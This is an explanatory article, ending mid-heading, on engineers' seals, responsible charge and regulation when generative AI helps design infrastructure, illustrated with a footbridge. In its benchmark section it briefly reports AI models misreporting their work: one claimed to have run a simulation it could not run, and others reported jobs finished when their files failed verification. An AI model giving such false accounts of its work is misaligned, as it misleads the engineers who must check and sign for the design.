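# Human oversight and designer accountability when generative AI supports engineering and infrastructure design

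## How a design gets sealed and where generative AI enters

In much of the world, engineering design is regulated. Before a contractor builds a bridge, a school or a water main, a person with recognised qualifications normally has to sign the design, and in North America that person also stamps it with a personal seal. The signer is then accountable for the design. A licensing board can demand an explanation and withdraw their right to practise, and a court can order them to pay if the design hurts someone. Generative AI, software that produces text, drawings, code or models on request, can now draft many of the documents that these people sign. Human oversight here means that a person can understand, question, change or reject what the software produces before anyone builds from it. The American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE) reported in March 2026 that architects and engineers are adamant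 about keeping that oversight.

### A footbridge from concept to construction

Suppose a town wants a steel footbridge, 20 metres long and 2.5 metres wide, over a stream in a park. The town, as owner, sets the brief, pays for the bridge and will maintain it for decades. It hires an engineering firm, where a designer, often a junior engineer, gathers the site survey, flood levels and soil tests and compares a few forms, such as a pair of girders, a truss or perhaps a timber arch. A licensed engineer in the firm, called the engineer of record, directs the work and will seal the final documents. In *Seals and Signatures Evidence of Responsible Charge by Design Professionals Part 4*, the specifications writer O'Beirne (2025) treats this term as equivalent to the engineer "in responsible charge", roughly the one who directly controls and supervises the work.

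Next, in the analysis, the designer adds up the loads from the steel's own weight, the wind, and a crowd. United States practice commonly assumes a crowd load of about 4.3 kilonewtons per square metre of deck. If two girders share the width, the crowd puts w = 4.3 × 2.5 / 2 ≈ 5.4 kilonewtons on each metre of each girder. A beam of length L supported at both ends bends most at the middle, where the bending moment is wL²/8, here 5.4 × 20² / 8 = 270 kilonewton-metres. The designer picks a girder that can carry this and the other loads with the margin the code requires, then checks vibration, because a footbridge that is strong enough can still bounce unpleasantly when people walk on it.

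Most structures are more complex than two girders, so engineers build a finite element model, which divides the structure into small pieces and solves for the forces in all of them together. Someone has to enter the coordinates of every joint, the members that connect them, the behavior of the supports, the materials and the loads. According to *Agentic Large Language Models for Automated Structural Analysis of 3D Frame Systems* (2026), this manual step is slow and error-prone, and it is a bottleneck in practice.

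The results then go into drawings and specifications. *AEC-Bench* (Mankodiya, Gallik and colleagues, 2026) describes a drawing set as a multi-page instruction package in which plans, details, callouts and notes refer to one another. The specifications set out materials and workmanship. If a drawing shows one grade of bolt and the specification another, the fabricator has to ask or guess, and the paper traces many project delays to inconsistencies of this kind. A checker, usually a second engineer in the firm who did not do the original calculations, reviews the set for such inconsistencies and for errors in the numbers.

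Once the checker's comments are resolved, the engineer of record seals the documents and the firm files them with the public authority. Before granting a permit, a plan reviewer there compares them with the code and may send them back with questions. The reviewer rarely repeats the whole analysis and does not take over the design.

The engineer's work continues after the permit. Contractors bid, and the winner sends in submittals, documents showing what it intends to fabricate and install. The engineer compares these with the drawings, answers questions from the site and signs changes. Changes need the same care as the original design. As far as O'Beirne knows, every state forbids anyone outside the sealing engineer's supervision to revise sealed documents. An addendum should therefore carry a seal if it moves a building's columns, but not necessarily if it only postpones the bid date.

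### What a licence and a seal are

In the United States, state boards license engineers. An applicant usually has to earn an accredited degree, work for about four years under licensed engineers and pass two examinations before using the title professional engineer, or PE. Wyoming passed the first licensing law in 1907, after its state engineer found untrained people signing maps for water-rights claims. Texas followed in 1937, months after a gas explosion killed close to 300 people at a school in New London. The general reasoning is that an owner cannot judge a structural calculation and the people who walk over the bridge never see it. A lawsuit after a collapse comes too late to protect them, so the state restricts beforehand who may do the work.

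A seal ties a document to a particular engineer's licence. Under the New York State Education Department's *Guidelines for Professional Engineering Practice in New York State*, a seal and signature indicate that the engineer takes professional responsibility for the work and that, to the best of the engineer's knowledge and ability, it is accurate, conforms to the applicable codes and follows normal standards of practice. They do not guarantee that a structure will stand. New York engineers must seal the plans, specifications and reports that they or their supervised subordinates prepare when these go to public officials.

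Sealing practice is stricter than the statutes. Every drawing sheet for permitting or construction normally gets a seal. Calculations often need one too, and O'Beirne recommends sealing a PDF copy, since anyone with access to a live spreadsheet can change it, knowingly or by accident. In some places even the preliminary design report needs a seal, because the owner cannot get certain permits unless it is sealed.

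An engineer may also seal some work that other people prepared. This matters for small footbridges, which towns often buy as factory-made kits. The New York State Education Department allows a licensed engineer to review and seal documents for a prefabricated structure after verifying that it meets the code at its site. The engineer has to write a thorough evaluation of the drawings, specifications and calculations and keep it for at least six years. The engineer should also expect others to treat the seal as acceptance of the whole design.

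### Who signs elsewhere

Canada's system is much like that of the United States, except that the profession regulates itself. Each province or territory has an engineering regulator, such as Professional Engineers Ontario, that licenses and disciplines individual engineers. The licensed engineer seals the final documents.

The United Kingdom has no general licence to practise engineering and no seal. Professional institutions award the protected title of Chartered Engineer, and clients ask for it, but the law does not limit ordinary structural design to people who hold it. Responsibility attaches to roles instead. For a footbridge over a public road, the highway authority normally requires both the designer and the checker to sign certificates. For building work in England, rules in force since 2023 generally require the client to appoint a competent principal designer.

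In German states, only listed architects and engineers may submit most building applications. For projects above a certain level of difficulty, the authority also brings in a *Prüfingenieur*, a state-recognised engineer independent of the designer, to check the structural calculations. In China, a registered structural engineer stamps the drawings, and the design firm, which needs its own state qualification, adds its seal.

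So the personal seal is mostly used in North America. The other systems have more people sign or give the firm more responsibility, but each still requires an identifiable person or organisation to be accountable for the design.

### AI tools along the same route

*Exploring the Promise and Potential Pitfalls of AI in Structural Engineering* (Clayton, 2026) gives Asterisk as an example at the concept stage. This tool, by the engineering firm Thornton Tomasetti, generates and compares conceptual designs. For the footbridge, such a tool would lay out girder, truss and arch options for the designer to compare early. Block (2026), in *Can AI Co-Design Structures?*, connected a language model to a structural modelling library so that a typed request becomes a model made of explicit beams and columns, which an engineer can inspect and edit. Block presents this as a proof of concept with preliminary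 results.

For analysis and detailing, researchers have built agents (language models that carry out several steps with other software) that write finite element models from a plain-language description. Clayton also lists Pathw.ai, a commercial program for designing connections between steel members, and chatbots that answer questions from steel specifications and other vetted references. *Vibe Building* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) and *Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describe agents that revise a design until a solver shows that it complies with the design code.

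The most abrupt change has been in drawing, which also accounts for much of the labour. Niknaz Aftahi, who runs a platform for design technology, told ASCE that documentation takes about 70% of an architect's time on a project. In *AI Can Draw Blueprints Now*, the architect Gallagher (2026) gave 13 models the same rough sketches of a simple house, with an older drawing set as a reference, and asked each for a complete construction set. No model from before September 2026 could draw the floor plans without significant layout errors. Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released that month, produced a set that Gallagher judged good enough for a building permit after he gave it written comments and two rounds of marked-up corrections. He compared its mistakes to those of a talented but inexperienced person. This is one architect's verdict on one small house, and the models were not compared on equal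 terms, because he gave the most feedback to the one with the best first draft. These limits do less to weaken the finding that a model could respond to ordinary redlines.

Tools for checking documents are less advanced, or at least the published evidence is older. Mankodiya and colleagues tested models from early 2026 on 196 review tasks built on real public-sector documents, many with errors the researchers had inserted. The best setup scored 71.8 out of 100 at finding conflicts between specifications and drawings. The best score for reviewing submittals was 23.1, largely because the models reported many problems that were not there. The models caught every callout error that was visible from the text alone, but scored 5% when they had to follow a line on the drawing to see what the callout pointed at. Gallagher's results suggest that newer models read drawings better, though he did not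 test them as reviewers.

Firms are adopting the tools anyway. Chakraborty (2026) reports in *Octave advances AI workflows with engineering partners* that the contractors MAIRE and Fluor are developing AI for compliance checks on piping diagrams and for reviews of 3D models. In China, the Beijing Daily (北京日报) report *当设计师遇到AI，国产工程软件迈入智能体时代* (2026) covers the launch of PKPMAgent 2.5 and describes a shift from AI as an add-on to engineering software to AI built into its core. Liu (2026) writes in *Bentley Systems’ Year in Infrastructure award winners* that AI had also "taken root" among the entrants to an infrastructure competition in Singapore in October.

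### How they differ from ordinary analysis software

Clayton points out that structural codes consist largely of rules and equations, and that commercial programs have used them to size common members for decades. Such a program returns the same answer whenever it gets the same input, and its method is in a manual, so a checker who doubts the 270 kilonewton-metres can look up the formula and redo the calculation.

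A generative model builds its output step by step from patterns in its training data. It has no documented method for arriving at a girder size, and the same request can lead to a different design on another day. Han, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *PLE*, measured this variation on 85 engineering tasks. They ran the strongest model, Claude Opus 5.5, three times on every task in each of seven software setups. Its average score over the whole set barely changed between runs. But an engineer designing one footbridge relies on a single run, and on individual tasks the best and worst of the three runs differed by an average of 15.4 points out of 100, and by 30 points or more in over a sixth of cases.

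Many newer tools combine the two kinds of software, with the language model setting up the problem and a conventional solver doing the arithmetic. *Automating structural reliability analysis with a multi-agent large language model framework* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares this approach with direct answers from a language model on 20 problems that involve calculating the probability that a component fails. In one of them, a steel column buckles if the load P exceeds π²EI/L², where E is the stiffness of the steel, I describes the shape of the cross-section and L is the length. All four quantities are uncertain, and the true failure probability is about 1 in 250. When asked directly, a language model gave a figure nearly nine times too high and wrote that it had run a simulation, which it had no means of doing. Across all 20 problems, the median error was 76.6% for direct answers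 and 3.8% when a team of models wrote code for a validated solver. The model in the direct test was small, with its reasoning mode off and no tools, so the 76.6% figure indicates little about the best current systems.

In one of their failed cases, the solver ran without a fault on a bridge girder but returned a failure probability about nineteen times too low. The software had chosen an approximation that suits gently curved problems, and this one was strongly curved. Running the same code again would have given the same wrong number. Repeatability makes an error easier to trace, but someone still has to notice that the method does not fit the problem. This was true of engineering software long before language models.

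### What the tools can do on real engineering tasks

Exam-style questions leave little room to measure further improvement in AI models. Eight of the eleven models tested in *EngTrace* (2025) answer at least 96% of its templated civil engineering problems correctly, and four get every structural analysis problem right. Models do not perform this well on complete engineering jobs.

The 85 tasks by Han and colleagues at Google come closest to testing billable work. Each comes with about 61 project files, including superseded revisions and irrelevant sheets. In a typical task, the model must compare the spreadsheet with the drainage drawings and provide a corrected cost estimate in a memo ready for signature. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, at 50.6% overall, with 69.9% on civil tasks and 46.6% on structural ones. Each task took it about an hour and cost about $17.

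These percentages are average marks, and the marking scheme matters for reading them. For 41 of the tasks, which engineers and AI agents wrote together, the usual formula is

s = 0.4p + 0.6GO′

where p is the share of all constraints the design meets and O′ measures how far it improves on a plain compliant design, for instance in cost. G is 1 if the design meets every hard constraint on safety and feasibility, and 0 if it breaks any. On these tasks the best system met 91% of the constraints on average, yet only 41.3% of its items met every hard one. For an engineer deciding whether to seal, the second number is the relevant one, since a bridge that satisfies nine requirements in ten is not a bridge anyone can sign for. On the other hand, the developers kept reworking these 41 tasks until a strong agent no longer did well on them, and all ten structural tasks are in this group. The scores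 show that a hard remainder exists. They do not show that AI fails half of routine structural work.

*EngiWorld* (Gao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can operate the professional programs themselves, from drafting to simulation. The best of seven models scored 44.7 out of 100. On tasks that pass a design through several programs in turn, as when a bridge design goes from model to analysis to drawings, only 3.6% of runs succeeded. Most failed runs either ran out of turns or ended with the model reporting the job finished although its files did not pass verification.

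*PolyBridgeBench* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on designing bridges that vehicles must cross in the simulator of the video game Poly Bridge. With a tight material budget and three attempts, the best model succeeded on 50.8% of 189 levels, and on 15% of the levels that combined several constraints. Under a looser budget, one model produced a bridge that obeyed all the stated rules on 92.1% of levels, but the vehicles got across on only 12.2%. A game simulator is very different from a building code, and several of these models are well behind the current best. Still, that model's bridges usually followed the rules and failed to carry the vehicles, which would worry a plan reviewer, who mostly checks whether a design follows the rules.

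### The argument in six premises

Alastair MacGregor, who leads the property and buildings business at the engineering firm WSP, described the engineer's position to ASCE this way: "you've got to stamp the drawings and say that you're in responsible charge". Behind that remark is an argument whose conclusion is that a licensed person must control, review and sign every design that AI helps to produce. It needs six premises:

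1. Someone must answer for a design that can kill. If the footbridge collapses, there has to be somebody who must explain the design and can face sanctions for it.
2. A tool cannot be that somebody.
3. Whoever answers for the design must have had control over it while it took shape.
4. A human reviewer catches the errors that the tool makes.
5. No other check, whether by software or by another institution, does as well.
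6. People competent to do this reviewing will remain available, even as AI takes over the work on which engineers have traditionally learned their trade.

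## What responsible charge requires when AI drafts the design

United States licensing law already requires that whoever answers for a design must have controlled it. An engineer may seal a document only after being in responsible charge of the work. The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), the association of state licensing boards, publishes a model law for states to adopt or adapt. It provides the usual definition of responsible charge, which is "direct control and personal supervision" of engineering work.

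The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) quotes this definition in a position statement and adds to it. Under the statement, the engineer takes an active part from conception to completion, and either makes the engineering decisions personally or has authority over the people who make them. Reviewing finished drawings without having helped develop the design does not count, and NSPE makes no exception for careful review. For the town's footbridge, the engineer would have to be involved when the firm chooses girders over a truss and settles the crowd load, before there are drawings to check. That is harder to arrange when a tool turns a typed request into a drawing set in one run, because the choices in between may be made without an engineer.

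States have adapted the model wording, and some of the changes matter for AI. The Alabama Administrative Code adds legal responsibility for the work. Maryland's statute, in the copy that CounselStack publishes, applies the term to engineering that requires "initiative, professional skill, and independent judgment". California is more permissive than NSPE. Under the California Code of Regulations' *Responsible Charge* section, an engineer who keeps independent control can either make the engineering decisions or review and approve them. Until May 2024, engineers in North Carolina could exercise responsible charge only over employees, according to NC Construction News' *Rules regulating how Professional Engineers exercise “Responsible charge” have changed*. The state now judges responsible charge by what the engineer does while the work develops, regardless of who drafts it.

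### How the ethics board treated computers

NSPE also has a Board of Ethical Review, which applies the society's code of ethics to short, anonymous cases. The code forbids engineers to sign a plan "not prepared under their direction and control", and in Case 86-2 the Board had to decide how much control that requires. The chief engineer of a large firm was sealing plans prepared by his staff, who included unlicensed graduates. He had helped to set the concept and design requirements, followed the progress of the work and answered technical questions. He did not check each design in detail because the firm had too many projects and he trusted the people he had hired. According to a later NSPE opinion, the Board found this unethical, and its reading of "direction" and "control" even suggested that an engineer had to do every task personally before sealing.

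Many engineers objected that this would make ordinary practice in large firms a breach of the code. In Case 90-6 the Board agreed that the code "must not impose an impossible or idealistic standard upon engineers". The chief engineer could seal plans he had not prepared himself, as long as he had checked and reviewed them "in some detail". The Board called this a clarification rather than a reversal, and the wording changed only slightly from the earlier opinion, which had required review "in detail".

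In Case 90-6, one engineer sealed documents that he had prepared on a CADD system (computer-aided drafting and design), and another sealed documents that people under his direction had prepared on one. The Board approved both. NSPE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice* quotes the opinion at length, including the Board's reservations. The Board saw programs that only draw as an improvement in drafting, but it worried more about programs that also design, because an engineer without the right training might use one as "a crutch or substitute for judgement". It already expected artificial intelligence to be the next step.

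Neither case quite covers an engineer who reviews an AI design. An engineer given a finished set of AI drawings may check them in detail without having taken any part in the design, whereas the chief engineer in Case 86-2 had taken part in the design but skipped the detailed check.

### Case 24-2

The Board considered generative AI in Case 24-2. Client W hired Engineer A, a licensed environmental engineer with several years of experience, to write a report on an organic compound that is an emerging contaminant and to prepare plans and specifications for changes to groundwater infrastructure. The report included an analysis of groundwater data from the same site, which Engineer A had observed for over a year. Engineer A was technically strong but less confident as a writer, and the mentor who used to review the drafts had just retired.

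Engineer A used AI for both the report and the plans. For the report, the engineer put the client's information into an open-source language tool and refined the prompts a few times to get a first draft. Engineer A then checked the key facts against journal articles, searched the web for copied phrasing and changed some of the wording. Engineer A sealed the report, marked it as a draft and sent it to the client with no mention of AI. For the plans, Engineer A used a drafting tool that was new to the market and that the engineer had never tried, reviewed the output only cursorily and made a few adjustments for the site.

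Client W found the report satisfactory, though it read as if two people had written it. The client sent back the plans, which had misaligned dimensions and lacked safety features that local regulations required.

The Board considered three questions:

1. Was it ethical to use AI for the report, given the thorough check?
2. Was it ethical to use AI for the design documents, given only a high-level review?
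3. If the use of AI was acceptable, did the engineer have to disclose it to the client?

The Board's answer on the report was partly yes. Engineer A was competent in the subject and had checked the text thoroughly, much as one would check an intern's draft, so the report remained under the engineer's direction and control. But the Board faulted the engineer for not citing technical authorities and for uploading the client's information without permission, which it equated with putting the information in the public domain. The second finding relies on a loose use of "open-source". An open-source model running on the firm's own computer would not have disclosed anything, so where the software runs matters more than its licence.

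On the plans, the Board held that Engineer A committed a breach by sealing the documents without having kept responsible charge over the tool and its output, but that using the tool was not wrong in itself. The Board again compared AI to an engineering intern. The engineer should set guidelines and constraints, challenge the output, and accept it only after understanding it and finding that it meets professional standards, but Engineer A had done little of this.

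The two findings are less consistent than they seem. When the Board condemned the plans, it quoted the NSPE position statement, under which reviewing work after it has been prepared is not enough. Yet Engineer A's main work on the report also came after the software had drafted it, and the Board accepted that. The report did differ in that Engineer A had gathered the material, steered the prompts and knew the site, but the Board still seems to have decided on the quality of the review, which is the test from Case 90-6. The plans failed both tests, so the Board did not have to choose between them. It has therefore not ruled on the harder case, in which an engineer reviews a finished AI design very well.

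The Board was also inconsistent on disclosure. In its discussion, it wrote that AI had "fundamentally shaped" both documents, which warranted disclosure under the rule on crediting others. In its formal conclusion, it found that engineers have no professional or ethical obligation to disclose AI use, as with other design software, unless the contract requires it. It also advised engineers to consider disclosure when AI plays a significant role. An engineer would probably be safest treating the conclusion as the rule and the discussion as good practice.

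### What regulators have added

NCEES adopted Position Statement 6.10 on AI in 2025 (NCEES, 2025), and the Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors sent the full text to its licensees under the title *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026). Under the statement, licensed professionals keep ultimate responsibility for decisions, may not use AI to work outside their competence, and must make independent checks before anyone acts on an output. The results should be verifiable, with a record of methods, data sources and assumptions. The "Responsible Charge" section refers to overseeing and validating "all critical processes" but does not mention taking part in the design from the start, so an engineer who came in at the end could argue that a full validation is enough.

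The statement leaves the details to the state boards and encourages them to write their own guidelines or rules. NCEES has not moved quickly on the model law. For its annual meeting in August 2026, the committee responsible for that law proposed 13 motions on matters such as references, examinations and continuing education. None of the motions published in NCEES (2026) mentions AI or redefines responsible charge.

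The North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors had already approved its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025) in July 2025. A licensee who uses AI must exercise direct control, oversee all input data, and be able to reproduce the output without AI. The guidelines also apply the state's existing rule on responsible charge, under which the engineer examines and directs the work throughout its development, with authority to change or reject it. The engineer has to be able to answer questions about the decisions and should keep records of inputs, outputs and calculations. The guidelines are much closer to the NSPE position than to the NCEES statement.

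Architects have a similar concept, "responsible control". At a workshop in June 2024, 150 members of architects' licensing boards discussed what AI should change about it. Their opinions on regulation were divided, according to the statement by the National Council of Architectural Registration Boards (NCARB) in Building Enclosure's *NCARB’s Issues Statement on the Use of AI in Architecture*. They came close to agreeing that regulators should not restrict useful technology or judge individual tools, and that architects must stay in responsible control of anything they seal. NCARB left open whether the present limits of responsible control suit AI tools.

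Canadian regulators give more guidance on method, though they disagree on how to classify AI tools. In Alberta, APEGA's *Guidance for Registrants Regarding the Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025) treats AI results like those from software, calculators or lookup tables, and the licensed professional must confirm that they are accurate and appropriate. This approach is simple to apply, but it does not account for how generative models' outputs vary between runs.

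Engineers and Geoscientists BC's *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Professional Practice* (2024), which Ontario's regulator has adopted as a guideline, is more cautious. It lists lack of repeatability among the risks and advises engineers not to rely on AI outputs in work with safety risks unless they understand the "underlying processes and reasoning". If that means tracing how a language model arrived at a girder size, nobody can do it, so the advice would rule out using generative AI to design a footbridge.

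The May 2026 *Practice Guideline for the Use of AI in Professional Work* from PEGNL, Newfoundland and Labrador's regulator, accepts that engineers cannot inspect the internal logic of most language-model tools. To compensate, it asks them to test the tool on problems with known answers, check how much the output shifts when the inputs change, look into the vendor, and have the output independently reviewed before relying on it. This approach seems more workable because it depends on evidence that engineers can collect.

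European guidance is more general. Engineers Europe, a federation of national engineering bodies, recommends in its *Advice Note on AI* (2026) that AI support professional judgement rather than replace it. The United Kingdom has no seal and therefore no direct counterpart to responsible charge, but England's principal designer role comes close. The principal designer must plan, manage and monitor the design work during the design phase, which would be difficult for someone who first sees the design when it is complete.

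The Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS), whose members value property and manage building costs in Britain and abroad, has a standard called *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in surveying practice*, which took effect in March 2026. When AI materially affects a service, members must apply professional judgement to the output and record in writing how reliable they consider it. The standard does not cover structural design itself, but RICS members often work on the same projects as engineers.

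### Which texts bind, and a bill that failed

Only some of these texts have legal force. Statutes and board rules do, including the definitions of responsible charge in Alabama, Maryland, California and North Carolina. So do the bylaws behind British Columbia's advisory, which require direct supervision, documented checks and, for high-risk work, an independent review. The RICS standard binds RICS members and RICS-regulated firms.

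The NCEES, NSPE and NCARB statements and the Engineers Europe note are only advisory. Idaho's board told its licensees that Position Statement 6.10 is not part of Idaho law or rule. APEGA describes its practice notices as general advice, but licensees must follow the Alberta standard on authenticating work, which the notice applies to AI.

Some guidance falls between binding rules and advice. The North Carolina guidelines are not a rule, but they use the word "shall", and the board that wrote them also decides whether a licensee has broken the rule they interpret. PEGNL warns its members that failing to follow its guidelines could lead to discipline. It also says that members cannot defend a bad result by blaming the software. Even purely advisory texts may influence a court's view of the standard of care.

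The original version of SB 1011, a California bill, would have required a licensed engineer to review and approve any "engineering decision" that a high-risk automated system produced for a gas or electric utility, such as a change to the design of a circuit or a gas pipeline. Senator McNerney introduced the bill in February 2026 with several unions as sponsors, including one that represents engineers and scientists. The California Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications describes the original version in its analysis *SB 1011* (2026).

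Several utilities opposed the bill, and the committee's analysis gives a good reason for changing it. The bill defined an automated system so broadly that it covered automatic reclosers, which cut power on a faulty line and restore it if the fault clears, and gas valves that shut in an earthquake. These devices protect people because they do not wait for approval. The amendments of April 22 narrowed the bill to AI models and left the standards to the state's utilities commission. They also removed the licensed engineer's review. The California board's staff noted the removal in the papers for the July session, *Meeting of the Board for Professional Engineers, Land Surveyors, and Geologists* (2026), but were content that the bill still described AI as a complement to engineers' judgement.

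The April version of the bill gave a useful account of what a reviewer needs. Reviewers had to have relevant expertise and enough information and time to evaluate the output. They had to be free to reject it without penalty, and no workflow or performance target could make rejection impractical. In May, legislators replaced these conditions with a general instruction to require human review of high-risk uses. LegiScan's *CA SB1011* (2026) records that the bill went to the inactive file on May 28 at McNerney's own request. It was still there at the end of August, the session's deadline for passing bills.

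### Three engineers and one truss

The texts are easier to compare using a concrete design. The example is again the 20-metre footbridge, this time a steel truss with 30 members, and the AI tool can produce the whole design.

Suppose the engineer of record fixes the loads, the steel grade and the clearance above flood level, and asks the tool for layouts. The engineer rejects one because an inspector could not reach the joints, and directs each later round until the design is finished. Nearly all the texts allow this. It is close to the Board of Ethical Review's comparison to an intern, and North Carolina would mainly add requirements to keep records and be able to reproduce the result. Some doubt remains about how many of the decisions are the engineer's, because a single round can change all 30 member sizes while the engineer looks only at total weight and deflection. An engineer who approves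 round after round on those two figures is in much the same position as the chief engineer in Case 86-2.

Now suppose a colleague generated the truss last week, and the engineer receives the finished set. The engineer recalculates every member, compares every dimension with the survey and finds no mistakes. Under the NSPE position statement, this engineer was not in responsible charge and may not seal the design. North Carolina's rule supports the same conclusion because it requires direction throughout the work, as does British Columbia's expectation that engineers be actively involved in whatever they delegate. California's wording, "reviews and approves", seems to allow the engineer to seal the design. So does Alberta's notice, as long as the engineer validates the design under the province's standard. New York's rule on factory-made bridges is a precedent for allowing it. Zana Raybon,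 executive director of Florida's engineering board, has asked whether an engineer can truly "review and approve" an algorithm's product. She did not answer the question, but pointed out that Florida law lets only a licensed engineer in responsible charge take responsibility.

There is a decent argument for the strict rule. Checking every line of a drawing can miss what was left out, such as the safety features missing from the drawings in Case 24-2. A finished drawing also doesn't show that the tool never accounted for, say, floating debris hitting the truss in a flood. Someone who helped set the design requirements can check the drawing against them.

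But an engineer who arrives late can make such a list. If the engineer works out the requirements from the site data, questions the assumptions and can send the truss back for a different layout, most of the design thinking has still taken place, in a different order. It is hard to see why this bridge would be less safe than one whose designer glanced at each round. The strict rule is easier to defend on the grounds that a licensing board can enforce it, since a board can ask for the sketches, instructions and rejected versions three years later, when it cannot easily tell how carefully an engineer read a drawing.

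The last engineer uses AI to optimise. With 20 steel sections available for each of its 30 members, the truss has 20³⁰ possible combinations, or about 10³⁹. No one can search through that many by hand, so the engineer could not have found the design the tool proposes, but can verify it by running a structural analysis and checking the results against the code's equations.

Whether that is acceptable in North Carolina depends on what it means to reproduce the output, which the board's guidelines do not settle. If the engineer must arrive at the same 30 sections without AI, it is not acceptable, though the tool itself might fail that test on a second run. Recomputing the proposed truss's forces and deflections with ordinary software may instead be enough, in which case it is acceptable. An intermediate reading would require the engineer to be able to design some acceptable truss for this span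 without AI, though perhaps a heavier one.

Engineers and Geoscientists BC's advisory has engineers consider nearly the same question, whether the users could have got the same result by conventional methods, but only as one part of a risk assessment. A "no" would therefore suggest more checking rather than a ban. PEGNL's guideline lists a case much like the truss example as appropriate use. In that case, AI optimises a structural design that someone made manually, and the engineer then verifies the result by hand against the code. Using AI to design the same truss could therefore be acceptable in Newfoundland and Labrador but a problem in North Carolina.

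The in-between reading is probably the best one. It keeps engineers from sealing kinds of structures they cannot design, which the Board of Ethical Review also refused to allow in Case 98-3, about an engineer who relied on a design CD-ROM in an unfamiliar field. It still allows optimisation, where a tool may be most useful to an engineer who is already competent. The literal reading would conflict with existing practice, since engineers have long sealed designs that rest on computer analyses too large to repeat by hand.

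### Telling the client

The texts conflict most openly on disclosure. The Board of Ethical Review found no duty to disclose beyond what the contract requires. Engineers and Geoscientists BC has no explicit requirement either, though it recommends considering whether to share the documented risks with the client. NCARB has put off deciding whether, when and how architects should declare their use of AI. North Carolina's guidelines cover records in some depth but do not mention telling the client.

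PEGNL requires disclosure to clients, regulators or stakeholders where AI materially influences a deliverable. Another passage in the same guideline requires traceable references to the tools in all professional documents that involved AI, so it may be unclear whether an engineer who used a chatbot only to tidy one paragraph has to report it. RICS members must tell clients in writing, before they start, when and for what purpose they will use AI with a material effect on the service.

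An engineer who has verified everything can reasonably argue against a general duty to disclose AI use, because AI is one more piece of software and responsibility for the design does not change with the program. The Board found no such duty in Case 24-2, but engineers have less freedom than that finding suggests. The Board also held that Engineer A needed the client's permission before uploading its information, and there is no practical way to get that permission without mentioning the tool. An engineer who sends confidential site data to an outside AI service therefore already has to make much of the disclosure to meet the duty of confidentiality. Engineers have a real choice about disclosure mainly when the tool runs inside the firm or the data is already public.

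### Seals without review

All of this assumes that the engineer who sealed the design looked at it. Sometimes nobody did, or the engineer who looked could not judge it. Engineers use the term "plan stamping" for cases where an engineer seals documents that he or she neither prepared nor supervised.

In NSPE's *Responsible Charge and Sealing Drawings* (Case 20-2), a public agency had chosen the repair method for each stretch of its underground utility lines and hired a firm to draw the plans. The firm's engineer was qualified to do the design and had reviewed the drawings, but had made none of the design decisions and had never received the data on the condition of the pipes. When the agency asked for a seal, the engineer objected. The Board agreed that sealing would be unethical and warned that arrangements like this can amount to plan stamping. The repairs may well have been the right ones,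 but the engineer could not know that without the condition data. An engineer who received an AI design without the survey and soil tests behind it would have the same problem.

When a seal is forged, the engineer it names has no part in the work. The Maryland State Board for Professional Engineers warns in *Illegal Use of Seals and Registration Numbers* that misuse of seals, once rare and local, has risen significantly in recent years. Complaints have named the freelance platforms Fiverr and Upwork. In one case, the misuse of three engineers' seals on freelance work was traced to Bangladesh. The fraud often comes to light only when an owner or a code official tries to contact the engineer named on the drawing.

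In Oklahoma, an engineer found his seal on an April 2025 permit application for a public bathing place at an apartment complex. He had not done the work, and in 2023 he had left the firm that submitted the application. The signature did not match the one on file, and the seal appeared altered. The firm did not answer the licensing board's questions or its subpoenas. After a hearing in January 2026, the board proposed fines of $20,000 each for the firm and for the man behind it, who had no current licence. In March, the Attorney General approved the action in the opinion *Oklahoma State Board of Licensure for Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors 2026-14A* (2026).

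Neither board mentions AI in these cases, and forging a seal has never required it. But a forger used to need someone who could draw a plausible set of plans, and current models can do that for a small house. Maryland's board recommends using digital signatures and routinely contacting engineers to confirm their involvement. Both should help against forgery, but a digital signature doesn't prevent a real engineer from signing plans without reviewing them.

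Licensing boards can punish that, but usually late. In the year to June 2026, the California Board for Professional Engineers, Land Surveyors, and Geologists completed 449 complaint investigations of all kinds. It closed 269 without action and referred 163 for citations and 17 for formal discipline. Formal cases took an average of 841 days from the opening of the investigation until the decision took effect. In that time, a contractor could have built the footbridge and the town could have used it for a year. An investigator that late will learn little from the seal itself. The records that North Carolina and Newfoundland expect, which include the inputs, the tool's outputs and the checks, would at least give evidence of what the engineer did.

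## Why engineers hold that responsibility cannot pass to a tool

The rules on responsible charge assume that a person answers for a design, whatever software drafted it. Engineering societies tend to defend this assumption in a sentence or two. ASCE writes in *Policy Statement 573* (2024) that "AI cannot be held accountable" and that it cannot replace a professional engineer's training, experience and judgement.

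Whether AI can replace an engineer's judgement depends on how good the tools become, and they are improving quickly, but the claim about accountability does not depend on that. Even if a model designed safer footbridges than any engineer, people would still need to settle who must explain the design, and who can lose a licence, if one fell. ASCE gives no argument for the accountability claim in its short policy. The argument rests on the first three of the six premises: someone must answer, a tool cannot, and whoever answers must have had control.

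### Four meanings of responsibility

After a structure fails, people use the word "responsible" for at least four things: causing the harm, being accountable for it, paying for it, and having been able to prevent it. Being accountable means having to explain the decisions behind the harm and facing a sanction if the explanation is not good enough. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart made a similar list in 1968, as Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) recount in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*. They complain that people debating AI rarely make clear which sense they mean.

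Suppose a flood drives a tree trunk into a town's footbridge and brings it down. The trunk caused the collapse. The town's insurer may pay for a new bridge even if nobody did anything wrong. The engineer of record has to explain whether the design allowed for debris, and if not, why not. The last person who could have kept people off the bridge may be a park worker who saw the trunk upstream.

An AI tool can cause harm, as a bad weld can, and its vendor might pay for it. ASCE's claim is only about who must answer for the harm. Engineers add that this should be someone who could have prevented the harm. After a hotel collapse in 1981, a court had to distinguish between these meanings of responsibility.

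### One rod or two

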